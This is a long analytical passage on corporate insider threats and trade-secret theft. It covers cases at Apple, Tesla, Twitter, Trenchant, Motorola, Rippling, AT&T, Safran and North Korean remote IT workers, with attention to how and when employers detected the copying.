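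Chen agreed to let the investigators look at his devices. They found that he had backed up his entire work computer to his own equipment, Business Insider reported from the criminal complaint. The backup included more than 2,000 files of manuals, schematics and diagrams. They also found over a hundred photographs of his computer screen. Apple's system displayed his name on the screen, so it appeared in many of the photographs. This helped to prove who had taken them but had not alerted anyone at the time.

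Chen's explanations account for only part of this. He said he took the photographs to support applications for other jobs within Apple, and kept the files as "insurance" in case the company dismissed him. Apple had put him on a performance improvement plan in December 2018, which gave him reason to worry about his job. But the earliest photographs dated from June, a few weeks after he started, according to an account of the complaint on MacSurfer, so worry about the plan cannot explain them.

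He had also applied to two outside companies, one of them a Chinese developer of self-driving cars. Agents arrested him the day before he was due to fly to China, he said to visit his sick father. The Chinese company is a possible recipient of the material, and *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019) treats his link to it as part of the accusation. But no public evidence shows that the company received any of the material or knew that he had it.

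Chen pleaded not guilty. The case was still pending when Zhang went to court for sentencing in 2024, and 林 reported no outcome in November 2026, almost eight years after the arrest. If the allegations are correct, Chen's case is the clearest example of repeated taking at Apple. It also lasted far longer than Zhang's downloads, probably in large part because Chen had not resigned. Apple had just lost material to two departing employees from the same project, yet it did not notice a new employee copying his whole computer until a colleague happened to see him.

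### Tesla: a leaver, a newcomer and a refused bribe

Tesla's suit against Guangzhi Cao resembles the Zhang case and involves the same new employer, Xpeng. Cao worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and was one of about forty people with direct access to its source code. In a complaint filed in March 2019, Tesla alleged that he had uploaded more than 300,000 files and directories to a personal cloud account before leaving in early January. Tesla also accused him of deleting 120,000 files from his work computer and clearing his browser history in his last days at the company.

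Cao admitted in his reply that he had uploaded archives of the source code in late 2018, while he still worked for Tesla. He denied stealing anything and said he had tried to remove all of Tesla's files from his devices. Xpeng denied any part in the matter, and Tesla did not make it a defendant. Cao and Tesla settled in April 2021, with Cao paying an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether the code was stolen or whether anyone at Xpeng saw it. How long Tesla took to detect the copying is known only roughly. It had enough evidence to sue eleven weeks after Cao left, and much of what it alleged about his last days is the kind of information a company gets by examining a returned computer.

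Alex Khatilov was accused of copying files at the start of a job rather than the end. He joined Tesla as a software engineer on 28 December 2020. In a complaint filed in January 2021, Tesla alleged that within three days he began moving thousands of internal scripts, small programs that automate its business processes, to a personal Dropbox account. Security staff noticed on 6 January and questioned him by video. According to Tesla, he hurriedly deleted files as the interview began and said he had transferred only a few personal documents. Tesla dismissed him the same day, and a federal judge ordered him to return the files. Khatilov told a newspaper that he had copied the files by accident while backing up a folder.

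An employer can therefore catch copying within days, even when no resignation prompts a check. Tesla's monitoring detected transfers to an outside account, the same general kind of event that Google recorded and ignored for more than a year in Ding's case. A new employee's copying is also easier to judge, because he has had little time to acquire reasons for moving thousands of files. Tesla has not publicly identified anyone Khatilov could have been working for, though his timing might suggest that he was a placed insider.

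In the summer of 2020 an outsider tried to recruit an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada. Egor Kriuchkov travelled from Russia to meet the employee and, after several days of socialising, offered $500,000, later raised to $1 million, for help in putting malicious software on Tesla's network. Kriuchkov's associates planned to copy company data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid.

The employee reported the approach and kept meeting Kriuchkov while the FBI listened. Agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles on 22 August. He pleaded guilty in March 2021 to conspiring to damage a protected computer, and that May a judge sentenced him to time served, about nine months. The employee never became a recruited insider, and the scheme called for a single act of help followed by extortion rather than a continuing supply of documents. The case shows that criminals will pay a great deal for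 an employee's access, but not how often employees accept, because those who do have good reason to keep quiet.

### Why a resignation exposes copying

When an employee resigns, the security team knows whom to check and roughly when any copying would have happened. The Ding case showed how hard it is to pick out a thief from a whole company's transfers. Reviewing one person's past month of activity takes an afternoon, and the team can compare it with that person's earlier months to see what is unusual. Zhang's weekend in the databases stood out at once in that comparison, although it might have been normal for a colleague with a different job. The employer also gets the leaver's laptop back and can ask questions at an exit interview.

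Departing employees are easier to detect because they hurry. Someone with two weeks left at a firm has to copy in days what a serving employee could copy over years, and departure reviews are best at finding the resulting spike in activity.

The review works much less well when the employee hides the next job. Zhang lost his access the day he named a competitor, while Wang named nobody, worked out his notice, and allegedly copied files on his last weekend. Apple alleged a similar sequence in a civil suit against Di Liu, an engineer on its Vision Pro headset who left for Snap in 2024. According to 9to5Mac, Apple said that Liu kept his access for the usual two-week notice period because he hid his next job, and that he downloaded thousands of documents three days before the period ended. Liu settled in March 2026 by returning confidential information and paying damages, under a *Stipulation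 of Dismissal* (2026) that a California judge approved.

Employees who know what the review involves can also prepare for it. In a complaint of July 2026 against OpenAI and two former employees, Apple (2026) alleged that one of them, Chang Liu, did not respond when the company tried to arrange an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his devices. Apple also claims that OpenAI told recruits in advance about Apple's exit checks and advised them to keep their next employer secret, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*. The same summary says Apple alleges that candidates still working there were told to bring real designs and prototypes to interviews. If Apple proves this, the job interviews served as a form of tasking. By December, Apple was alleging the theft of 481 trade secrets (Dent, 2026). OpenAI has filed a counterclaim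 accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's hardware information through employees who returned to Apple, which Apple denies.

Some ways of collecting information barely show up in file logs. In its suit against the phone maker Oppo, Apple alleges that Chen Shi, a sensor specialist, set up dozens of one-to-one meetings with Apple Watch engineers before leaving the company in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Claims Ex-Employee, China’s Oppo Stole Trade Secrets* (2025). The court refused to dismiss the claims against Oppo in 2026 but did not decide whether they are true, according to AppleInsider's *Oppo can't get accusations of Apple Watch trade secret theft dismissed* (2026).

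The lags in these cases are also short partly because of when the copying starts and when the firm checks for it. If an engineer starts copying a week before resigning and the firm checks the logs a month after the resignation, the lag can't exceed about five weeks. Like any sample of discovered cases, this one leaves out the copying that such checks missed. The same problem affects the finding, from collections of case files, that most theft of this kind happens near departure. Employers look hardest at people who are leaving, so they find more of the theft that those people commit.

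A departure review can also expose an older channel, but only if the investigator checks logs from far enough back. An investigator who pulls only the last thirty days of logs on an employee who has been leaking for two years will find a month of copying, and may reasonably conclude that it began when the employee decided to leave.

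## Employees paid or directed by an outsider while still in their jobs

The evidence of an outside recipient is much stronger in four other cases. The clearest is that of Peter Williams, who ran a company that makes hacking tools and admitted selling its software to a Russian broker over about three years. Two Twitter employees looked up critics of the Saudi government who were of interest to an adviser to a Saudi prince. Engineers at Motorola copied files for a rival that had hired them, and a payroll manager in Dublin said under oath that a competitor paid him every month to search his employer's systems.

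### Twitter: two employees and one recipient

Ahmad Abouammo's job gave him a legitimate reason to talk to Saudi officials. Twitter hired him in November 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa, and half of its users in the region were in Saudi Arabia. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One of the visitors was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince. The same day, Binasaker emailed him for help getting Twitter to verify the prince's account. Such requests were routine, so a manager reading the email would have seen nothing wrong.

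Binasaker and Abouammo met again in London in December. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, and they discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Twitter barred staff from accepting gifts worth more than $100, and Abouammo later tried to sell the watch for $42,000. *Criminal Complaint* (2019), an affidavit by the FBI agent Letitia Wu, describes the next eleven weeks using logs, emails and bank records.

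| Date | Binasaker | Abouammo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2014 | Meets Abouammo in London | |
| 12 December | | Opens @mujtahidd's private details |
| 5 January 2015 | | Opens them again |
| 17 January | Emails a file on @mujtahidd, "as we discussed in london" | |
| 27 January | | Opens @mujtahidd again |
| 3 to 5 February | Complains about a second account, @HSANATT | Opens @mujtahidd again |
| 7 February | | Opens both accounts |
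| 13 February | Wires $100,000 to a bank account in Lebanon | |
| 18 and 24 February | | Opens @mujtahidd twice more |

Abouammo looked at the @mujtahidd account on seven days over 74 days. The emails come close to instructions, because Binasaker named the accounts and Abouammo then opened them. Abouammo told the FBI that Binasaker had repeatedly asked him to look at @mujtahidd and that he had done so, but he denied passing on any private information.

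Nobody has direct proof that he did, because the two men used WhatsApp and investigators never recovered the messages. Abouammo's lawyers argued that handling complaints about accounts was part of his job. They also said that Twitter's internal tool displayed a user's email address and phone number whenever an employee opened a profile, so the logs could not prove that he had read them. The trial judge, Edward Chen, accepted that Twitter had given managers like Abouammo the tool to assess complaints. But Twitter's head of information security, Seth Wilson, testified that he could find no reasonable justification for the look-ups, Courthouse News reported.

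The money is harder to explain innocently. Binasaker sent $100,000 three times, in February 2015, July 2015 and January 2016, and only the first transfer arrived while Abouammo worked at Twitter. Binasaker apologized for the lateness of the second, which suggests that he thought he owed it. Abouammo, who had left the company seven weeks earlier, replied by asking whether Binasaker needed anything from Twitter. Abouammo said the money was for consulting, and he did keep forwarding Saudi requests to his former colleagues. That could explain the later transfers but not the first, which went to an account he had recently opened in his father's name.

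#### The second employee

By the time Abouammo left, Binasaker had another source. Abouammo had introduced him to Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who kept Twitter's site running and could see more user data than Abouammo. A go-between named Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, received Alzabarah's CV in February 2015. On 14 May Alzabarah flew from San Francisco to the Washington area to meet Binasaker and returned the same day. He accessed the @mujtahidd account a week later, the day before Abouammo's last day at work.

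Neither man collected for much more than six months, but Binasaker's access to Twitter lasted 341 days, with an 86-day gap between the two men's collection. Studying each employee separately would give two short cases, but Binasaker had one longer channel, which continued after its first source resigned.

Alzabarah fled to Saudi Arabia and has never stood trial, so the case against him remains a set of allegations. According to Wu, he opened the private data of more than 6,000 users between 21 May and 18 November 2015. About 5,500 of those users came up on a single day in June, possibly through bulk searches, so the total is a poor measure of how steadily he worked. He returned to the @mujtahidd account on at least nine days.

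The evidence that Alzabarah passed on user data is stronger than in Abouammo's case. On 6 June 2015 he accessed four users' accounts within half an hour. About five hours later Binasaker saved a note in his own email account describing the same four users. It gave one man's suspected name and the time of his last login, which was earlier that day. Twitter had given the Saudi authorities some data on this man under a procedure for life-threatening emergencies, but that was before the login. For two of the other users, Twitter's records contained no Saudi request. Binasaker must therefore have had another source, and the timing strongly suggests it was Alzabarah.

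Prosecutor Colin Sampson also told the jury at Abouammo's trial that Binasaker kept a "shopping list" of users for Alzabarah to look up, according to Courthouse News. Phone records from 29 May are consistent with this claim. Binasaker called Alzabarah at 9:26 a.m., and at 9:27 Alzabarah opened an account he had not looked at before. Later that day the Saudi government made an emergency request to Twitter about the same user, and Twitter granted it. If the call was about that user, Alzabarah may have been helping officials decide which users to ask about.

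Wu's affidavit does not mention any payment to Alzabarah. Notes in Alzabarah's Apple account, which may be drafts he never sent, suggest that he wanted a lasting job and felt neglected by his second employer. In June he wondered whether a reward the Saudi government had announced for information on terrorism might apply to "us". In July he wrote that he and someone else had served "them" and received no credit. He wanted a permanent position that would secure his family's future, and a meeting every week or two.

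#### Discovery by outsiders

Twitter learned about Alzabarah from Western intelligence officials, who warned the company at the end of 2015 that the Saudis were grooming him, according to a 2018 New York Times article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saudis’ Image Makers*. When Twitter questioned him on 2 December, 195 days after he first accessed the @mujtahidd account, he said he had been curious. The company took his laptop and sent him home, and he flew out of San Francisco with his family at about seven the next morning.

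Twitter then examined what he had opened and found no evidence that he had given anything to the Saudi government, according to a passage quoted in Mediaite's *Stunning NYT Report Reveals Saudi Troll Farm, Suspected Saudi ‘Mole’ at Twitter*. The note about the four users was in Binasaker's email, which the FBI could search with a court's permission but Twitter could not. An employer that has only its own records to investigate can easily conclude that an employee was merely curious.

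There is no sign that Twitter noticed Abouammo's look-ups before he resigned. Both men could open private data that their jobs gave them little or no reason to see. Wu wrote that Twitter tightened access after December 2015, but Peiter Zatko, who led the company's security from 2020 to 2022, later alleged that insider threats there were "virtually unmonitored" and that about half of its 10,000 employees could reach sensitive systems and user data.

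#### The verdict and the appeals

A jury convicted Abouammo on six counts in August 2022, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five counts of fraud. To convict him as an agent, the jury had to find that he had agreed to open, monitor and pass on information for Binasaker. The verdict therefore supports the claim that he agreed to pass on information, but it doesn't identify a particular occasion when he did. Chen let the convictions stand, but called the proof of a wider conspiracy with Alzabarah and Almutairi "somewhat of a close call" because the three men's contacts had a plausible innocent explanation.

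Chen sentenced Abouammo to three and a half years in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in December 2024 but set aside the sentence because the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). The Justice Department's page for victims, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, listed a resentencing hearing for 26 June 2025. Abouammo left prison that month.

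The latest ruling concerns only the FBI's visit to Abouammo's Seattle home in October 2018. He told the agents he had an invoice for his consulting work, then went upstairs and created one while they waited. A San Francisco jury convicted him of falsifying a record. In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment on this charge because the trial should have taken place in Seattle, where he made the document, and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

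In its opinion, the Supreme Court said Abouammo gave a Saudi official confidential information in return for $300,000. The Court included this as background to a dispute over the trial's location, so it is not further evidence that he handed over the information. Neither man faced a trade secrets charge, so a count of trade secrets convictions misses this case.

### Trenchant: eight sales in about three years

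Trenchant, a unit of the US defence company L3Harris, finds flaws in other companies' software and writes exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into devices. Its most valuable products use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to general manager of Trenchant, according to Lawfare.

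Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of trade secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* summarises the facts he admitted. Between about 2022 and 2025 he used his access to a secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, which his employer meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. Several written contracts set a price for each initial sale and periodic payments for later support.

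These admissions cover repeated theft, delivery and continuing payment, so nobody has to infer that the channel existed from phone records or the timing of transfers. A news summary, *Ex-US Defense Contractor Executive Jailed for Selling Exploits to Russia*, dates the thefts from April 2022 to June 2025, about 38 months.

Eight components in 38 months is roughly one every five months. Software that flags unusually large transfers would have had little to detect, unlike in the case of Zhang's weekend of downloads at Apple. Williams nevertheless cost his employer $35 million, by his own admission.

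The contracts gave Williams a reason to keep in touch with the buyer. The US attorney put the total price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, the amount he reportedly received. If the rest was due in later payments, he could collect it only by continuing to help. A buyer who pays for support also gets more than the files, including the seller's knowledge of how the product works and what to do when it stops working.

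The admitted facts don't establish who approached whom first. The broker advertises for sellers, so Williams didn't need to be recruited, and he probably decided to steal on his own and found a regular buyer. There is no public evidence that the broker told him which components to steal. As general manager, he was well placed to know what Trenchant had and what would sell.

His position also helped him when the firm became suspicious. TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported from court papers that Trenchant learned in October 2024 that one of its products had reached an unauthorised broker. The company put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. Early in 2025 it dismissed a developer whom colleagues understood to be suspected of leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser. The developer told TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhone tools and had no access to the Chrome work.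 Prosecutors later said that Williams had stood by while another employee took the blame.

Trenchant therefore knew about the leak for months without knowing who was responsible, and if the summary's dates are right, the thefts continued for another eight months after the warning. The detection lag is about two and a half years if measured to October 2024, and more than three if measured to August 2025, when Williams confessed to the FBI. The second figure better reflects how long the channel was safe, because an inquiry run by Williams himself posed little danger to it.

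On 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. He also had to give up a house, watches and jewellery, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker. Although the broker's customers included the Russian government, Williams pleaded guilty only to trade secret theft, so the foreign connection would not be clear from the charge alone.

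Early court papers revealed even less. A reporter's account, *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*, says the first public accusation mentioned a buyer in Russia but not L3Harris, Trenchant or the fact that the secrets were exploits. A researcher who relied on that document would have missed most of what makes the case important.

### Motorola and Hytera: months of copying, nine years to a lawsuit

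In the 2000s Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, was struggling to develop digital models that could compete with Motorola's. In 2008 it hired three engineers from Motorola's operation in Malaysia. According to a federal appeals court in Chicago, which summarised the trial evidence in 2024, Hytera offered them well-paid jobs in exchange for Motorola's secrets. At Hytera's direction, the engineers downloaded thousands of technical documents and computer files, including source code, before they left Motorola. Prosecutors also alleged that some employees, while still at Motorola, opened its internal database and wrote emails about using the technology at Hytera.

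These engineers were recruited insiders. Hytera's direction amounts to tasking, and its job offers served as payment. The case falls between departure theft and a settled insider channel, because Hytera was already directing the copying but everyone involved expected the arrangement to end when the engineers left.

The copying appears to have lasted only months, but Motorola did not sue until March 2017, about nine years later. Hytera kept using the material in its products after the engineers had changed employers. The criminal indictment describes a conspiracy from 2007 to 2020, but those dates include Hytera's later conduct.

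In February 2020 a Chicago jury found Hytera liable and awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which the trial judge reduced to about $544 million. In 2024 the appeals court upheld the trade secret award of about $407 million but ordered a further cut to the copyright damages. Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets. The verdict and guilty plea make the evidence of the recipient's role unusually strong.

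### Rippling and Deel: a false lead in a lawyer's letter

Rippling and Deel are competing companies that sell payroll and personnel software. Keith O'Brien managed payroll for Rippling in Dublin. In an affidavit filed with Ireland's High Court in April 2025, he swore that he had been in contact with Deel about working for it, and that its chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, suggested he stay at Rippling and spy for Deel instead. O'Brien swore that he received €5,000 a month, mostly in cryptocurrency, and that he searched Rippling's internal messages and files for information Deel wanted.

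If the affidavit is true, this was a complete insider channel, with a recruiter, regular payment, assigned tasks and repeated deliveries over about four months. Rippling's own records support the affidavit's account of the searches. In its lawsuit, the company alleged that O'Brien searched for Deel's name in its messaging system about 23 times a day on average, although his work gave him little reason to.

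Rippling began to suspect a leak after a journalist sent it questions that drew on internal messages. As a trap, it created a messaging channel called "d-defectors" and put nothing of interest in it. On 3 March 2025 Rippling's general counsel sent a letter to Deel's chairman, its head of US legal affairs and one of its outside lawyers. The letter mentioned the channel and implied that it contained embarrassing remarks by former Deel employees. Within hours O'Brien searched for the channel's name.

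The trap worked because almost nobody could have known the name "d-defectors" without seeing the letter. O'Brien's earlier searches for "Deel" might have come from curiosity about a competitor, but his search for "d-defectors" that day was good evidence that a message had reached him from a recipient of the letter outside Rippling, directly or through others. The search alone didn't prove who had passed the message on, what O'Brien had supplied before or whether anyone had paid him.

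For those points the case relies heavily on the affidavit. O'Brien swore it while facing proceedings in Ireland, which gave him a reason to blame more senior people. He also swore that he had smashed his phone after a court ordered him to preserve it and hand it over, so the phone can't be used to confirm what he sent. Payment records and the other side's devices would be better tests of his account.

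Rippling sued Deel in a California federal court in March 2025. Deel denied breaking the law and asked the court to dismiss the case. It also sued Rippling in Delaware, accusing it of running a smear campaign and of having an employee pose as a customer to study Deel's products. These allegations too were untested when Deel made them, and they would not refute O'Brien's account even if they were true.

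### Money, jobs and pressure

The table separates what is known about each arrangement from the strength of the evidence. The lengths are collection spans.

| Insider | Who began it | Tasking | Reward | Delivery | Length | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo | Saudi adviser | Named accounts | Watch and $300,000, two-thirds of the money after he left | Inferred | 74 days | Jury verdict, partial admissions |
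| Alzabarah | Saudi adviser and a go-between | List of users | Hope of a post | Matching notes | 181 days | Untested allegations |
| Williams | Probably himself | None shown | Price plus periodic payments | At least eight components | About 3 years | Guilty plea |
| Motorola engineers | Hytera | Direction to copy files | Well-paid jobs | Hytera used the files | Months | Civil verdict, Hytera's plea |
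| O'Brien | Deel, after contact about work | Search requests | €5,000 a month | Sworn to | About 4 months | His affidavit; Deel denies wrongdoing |

Money is the most common reward, but the arrangement differed in each case. Williams sold separate products and was paid more for supporting them. O'Brien described something closer to a salary, which would pay him for being available even in a month when he found little. Abouammo's three transfers were equal but arrived five and six months apart, two of them after he could no longer access user accounts himself. The transfers don't show what Binasaker was paying for.

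A promised job makes an insider dependent on the outsider in a different way. Alzabarah complained about a lack of credit but kept looking up users, presumably because he would have lost the post he hoped for if he had left. Within a month of reaching Saudi Arabia, he was using an email address at a foundation that Binasaker ran. For the Motorola engineers, taking the job also ended the arrangement, because Hytera could no longer use them as insiders at Motorola.

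Pressure does not seem to have kept any of these employees in their jobs for long. Abouammo told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts was one reason he left Twitter, and that Binasaker was unhappy that he left. He had a motive to present himself as a reluctant helper, but he did resign. A recipient who pushes too hard may lose the source, so it helps to have a second one ready.

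An outsider's instructions are better evidence of a channel than payment, because they connect a particular request to a particular search. They also make the insider easier to catch, since the insider has to look for things outside their normal work and the employer can plant a false instruction, as Rippling did. Planting one works only if the employer already suspects where the material is going, and it would probably have failed against Williams, who seems to have chosen what to sell without anyone's guidance. His channel lasted about six times as long as the next longest in the table.

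In at least three of the four firms, the first warning came from outside. Intelligence officials alerted Twitter, Trenchant learned that a broker had one of its products, and a journalist's questions alarmed Rippling. Each firm had records or access lists that could help identify the insider, but at Trenchant the insider was directing the search.

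## Employees who open network access, and workers placed under false identities

Some insiders help an outsider get into their employer's network, and the outsider's access may last after the insider leaves. Bribed staff at an AT&T call centre did this for a man who sold phone unlocking, and US prosecutors allege that two employees of a French aerospace firm did it for Chinese intelligence officers. Peter Williams, by contrast, had to go back to Trenchant's network for every component he sold, so the Russian broker would have lost its supply on the day the company dismissed him. North Korean IT workers get access as employees, but the employer doesn't know who they are.

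### AT&T: from bribed staff to planted devices

AT&T, the US phone company, sold many phones at a discount or in instalments and locked them so they worked only on its network. Staff at its call centre in Bothell, Washington, could request an unlock for customers who had met the terms of their contracts. Anyone who got a phone unlocked sooner could switch to another network and stop paying. Muhammad Fahd ran a business that unlocked phones early, and he needed AT&T employees to do it.

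According to the Justice Department's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, Fahd contacted an employee on Facebook in June or July 2012 under the name Frank Zhang. He offered large sums for unlocking phones and asked the employee to recruit colleagues. The Justice Department's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2018) puts the start slightly earlier and gives these dates:

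| Period | What the bribed employees did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 to April 2013 | Submitted unlock requests from lists that Fahd sent | A new AT&T system made this harder |
| April to October 2013 | Installed malicious software and ran it at work | AT&T found the software |
| November 2014 to September 2017 | Connected devices that let outsiders into the network | No reason given; a grand jury indicted Fahd in 2017 |

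In the first year Fahd depended on employees working at their desks. When the new system slowed them down, he hired a software developer. The employees supplied confidential information about AT&T's computers and installed software that captured their colleagues' login details. The developer wrote a program that took commands from a server outside AT&T and sent unlock requests under the names of real employees, some of whom were not part of the conspiracy.

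The program could unlock far more phones, but it was also easier to notice. In September 2013 AT&T saw a surge of requests under three employees' credentials, Vice reported from the company's later lawsuit against the three. Some of the requests were milliseconds apart, faster than anyone could type. AT&T found the software in October and approached several of the employees running it, and they left the company.

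A year later Fahd was recruiting again and still paying one man who had installed the software in April 2013. In November 2014 Fahd sent this man a router from Dubai, and the man passed it to a second insider to connect. It is unclear whether the first man still worked for AT&T by then. If he had left, Fahd had lost little, because the man still served as a go-between.

The dates in the indictment cover about five and a half years, including a thirteen-month gap, although the Justice Department has called this a seven-year scheme. AT&T found the first run within 18 months. The second lasted 34 months, even though the company already knew that employees at that call centre had planted software for an outsider. Devices may be harder to find than a program that sends requests milliseconds apart.

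AT&T's examiners counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones, a little under the two million in the indictment, and put the loss at $201,497,430.94, or about $106 a phone. The indictment alleges more than $1 million in bribes, or more than 50 cents a phone. One insider allegedly received $428,500, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019). That is more than Abouammo got from his Saudi contact. Three of the bribed employees had pleaded guilty by August 2019. Fahd pleaded guilty in September 2020 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a Seattle judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to pay about $200.6 million in restitution.

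Fahd mostly paid employees to unlock phones, which falls outside the definition of an insider channel because an unlocked phone is not confidential material. In 2013 the employees also gave him confidential information about AT&T's systems at his request, but its purpose was to unlock phones, and nobody charged him with stealing trade secrets.

### Suzhou: one employee to plant the software, another to watch the investigators

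In October 2018 prosecutors in San Diego charged ten people over a series of computer intrusions between January 2010 and May 2015, aimed mainly at the design of an airliner engine. A French manufacturer was developing the engine with a US company. Two of the ten worked at the French firm's office in Suzhou, in China's Jiangsu province. No court has tried either of them, so the claims about them that follow are allegations. Fortune (2018) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the charges "purely groundless and fabricated".

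The Justice Department's *Indictment (Superseding)* (2018) attributes the operation to the Jiangsu arm of China's Ministry of State Security and divides the work at Suzhou as follows:

| Person | Alleged role |
|---|---|
| Zha Rong, intelligence officer | Oversaw the intrusion and received same-day reports |
| Chai Meng, intelligence officer | Coordinated the hackers and the insiders |
| An unnamed intelligence officer | Met the two employees and gave them instructions |
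| Liu Chunliang, hacker | Ran internet addresses that the malicious software contacted |
| Tian Xi, product manager | Installed the software on a company computer |
| Gu Gen, head of IT and security in Suzhou | Passed on news of the company's investigation |

The unnamed officer met Tian at a restaurant in mid-November 2013. On 27 November he offered to bring "the horse", a Trojan horse, which is a malicious program in disguise. He asked three times in December whether Tian had planted it. Tian installed it on a laptop on 25 January 2014, 59 days after the offer. Tian may have been reluctant or waiting for the right laptop.

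Gu's part was different. On 17 January the officer met him at the same restaurant, and Gu mentioned that the company was warning staff about a fake email from top management. The officer asked Chai, who said his group had sent a fake email, and the officer then told Gu. If this is true, Gu, who was in charge of the office's computer security, knew from that day who was attacking it.

On 19 February a company computer contacted one of the hackers' internet addresses, and US authorities alerted French officials. A week later the officer texted Chai that the French had asked Gu to look into that address. Within hours one of the hackers deleted it. The Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* describes Gu's message as a tip-off. As at Trenchant, the firm had given part of the inquiry to someone allegedly working against it.

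Tian's essential task took one morning, while Gu was useful for as long as he kept his job, and most useful once the company began to investigate. Neither man is accused of carrying documents out of the building, and the indictment contains no mention of payment to either.

Jurors in Cincinnati heard some of this evidence at the trial of Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same Jiangsu service. They convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret offences in November 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. Xu is probably the unnamed officer in the San Diego charges. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, the evidence showed that he recruited insiders at the French firm's site in China and told one of them to plant malicious software on the computer of a French colleague who often visited, to reach the company's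 network in France. Choosing a visitor's laptop makes sense, because it could take the software to places that Tian and Gu could not reach.

Despite the trial evidence about Suzhou, the jury made no separate finding that Xu was behind the hacking of the French company, and no finding at all against Tian or Gu. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the appeals court opinion that upheld the conviction, explains that jurors had to agree that Xu joined a conspiracy to steal aviation secrets, but not on any particular act within it. The opinion also identifies the French company as Safran.

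Safran's security problems allegedly continued after February 2014. That September, the hackers used one of its web domains to infect an Oregon company that made parts for the same engine, and they took data from it until May 2015. It is unclear from the indictment whether this depended on the software Tian had installed, and the group had other ways into its targets. But by the indictment's account, discovering one infected computer had not shut the hackers out of everything that belonged to Safran.

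### North Korean workers hired under false names

The Suzhou employees already had their jobs when the officer met them, whereas North Korea has its own people apply for jobs. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice issued on 13 October, describes thousands of state-controlled workers who seek remote jobs at Western companies, often under stolen identities. Helpers in the United States keep the employers' laptops in their homes, in what investigators call laptop farms, and the workers connect to these laptops from abroad. The state takes an estimated 85% to 90% of the revenue.

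Workers placed under false identities are placed insiders, although the state behind them usually seems to want their salaries more than their access. They are also a reason to be careful with the 2013 study that classed 6% of insider incidents as deliberate infiltration, because remote hiring has since become much more common.

Recent US prosecutions indicate the scale. The first three rows below come from two Justice Department publications, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) and *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026). The last row comes from charges the Justice Department (2026) announced on the same day as the FBI's notice.

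| Helpers | Dates of the scheme | Firms affected | Earnings | Average per firm | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | About $50,000 | Guilty pleas; 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Erick Prince and associates | June 2020 to August 2024 | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | About $15,000 | Prince: 18 months in prison; one associate awaiting trial |
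| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | About $62,000 | 18 months in prison |
| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena and others | 2019 to July 2025 | Over 70 | About $3 million | About $43,000 | Charged in October 2026; untried |

The firm counts should not be added, because one company may appear in several cases. Other helpers supplied identities rather than houses. Oleksandr Didenko received five years in prison for selling stolen identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. The prosecuted schemes are probably a small part of the whole. The four schemes in the table brought in about $9 million over several years, while the US Treasury estimated that all such workers brought in nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, as quoted by Hyde (2026) in *FBI*, a news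 summary.

#### How long a job lasts

The dates in the table show how long the helpers operated, not how long any worker stayed at a firm. Prosecutors have not published the lengths of individual jobs in these cases, but the earnings allow a rough guess. If a remote programmer costs a US company $100,000 a year, the average earnings per firm equal two to eight months' pay. The true figure could differ a good deal, because some jobs may have been part-time and a few may have lasted for years. Knoot's laptop farm ran for about 13 months, until the FBI searched his home on 8 August 2023, so no job that depended on it can have lasted much longer.

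If that guess is about right, the typical placement is much shorter than Williams's three years. The organisation behind it lasts longer than three years, because a team that loses one job applies for another.

#### Wages and secrets

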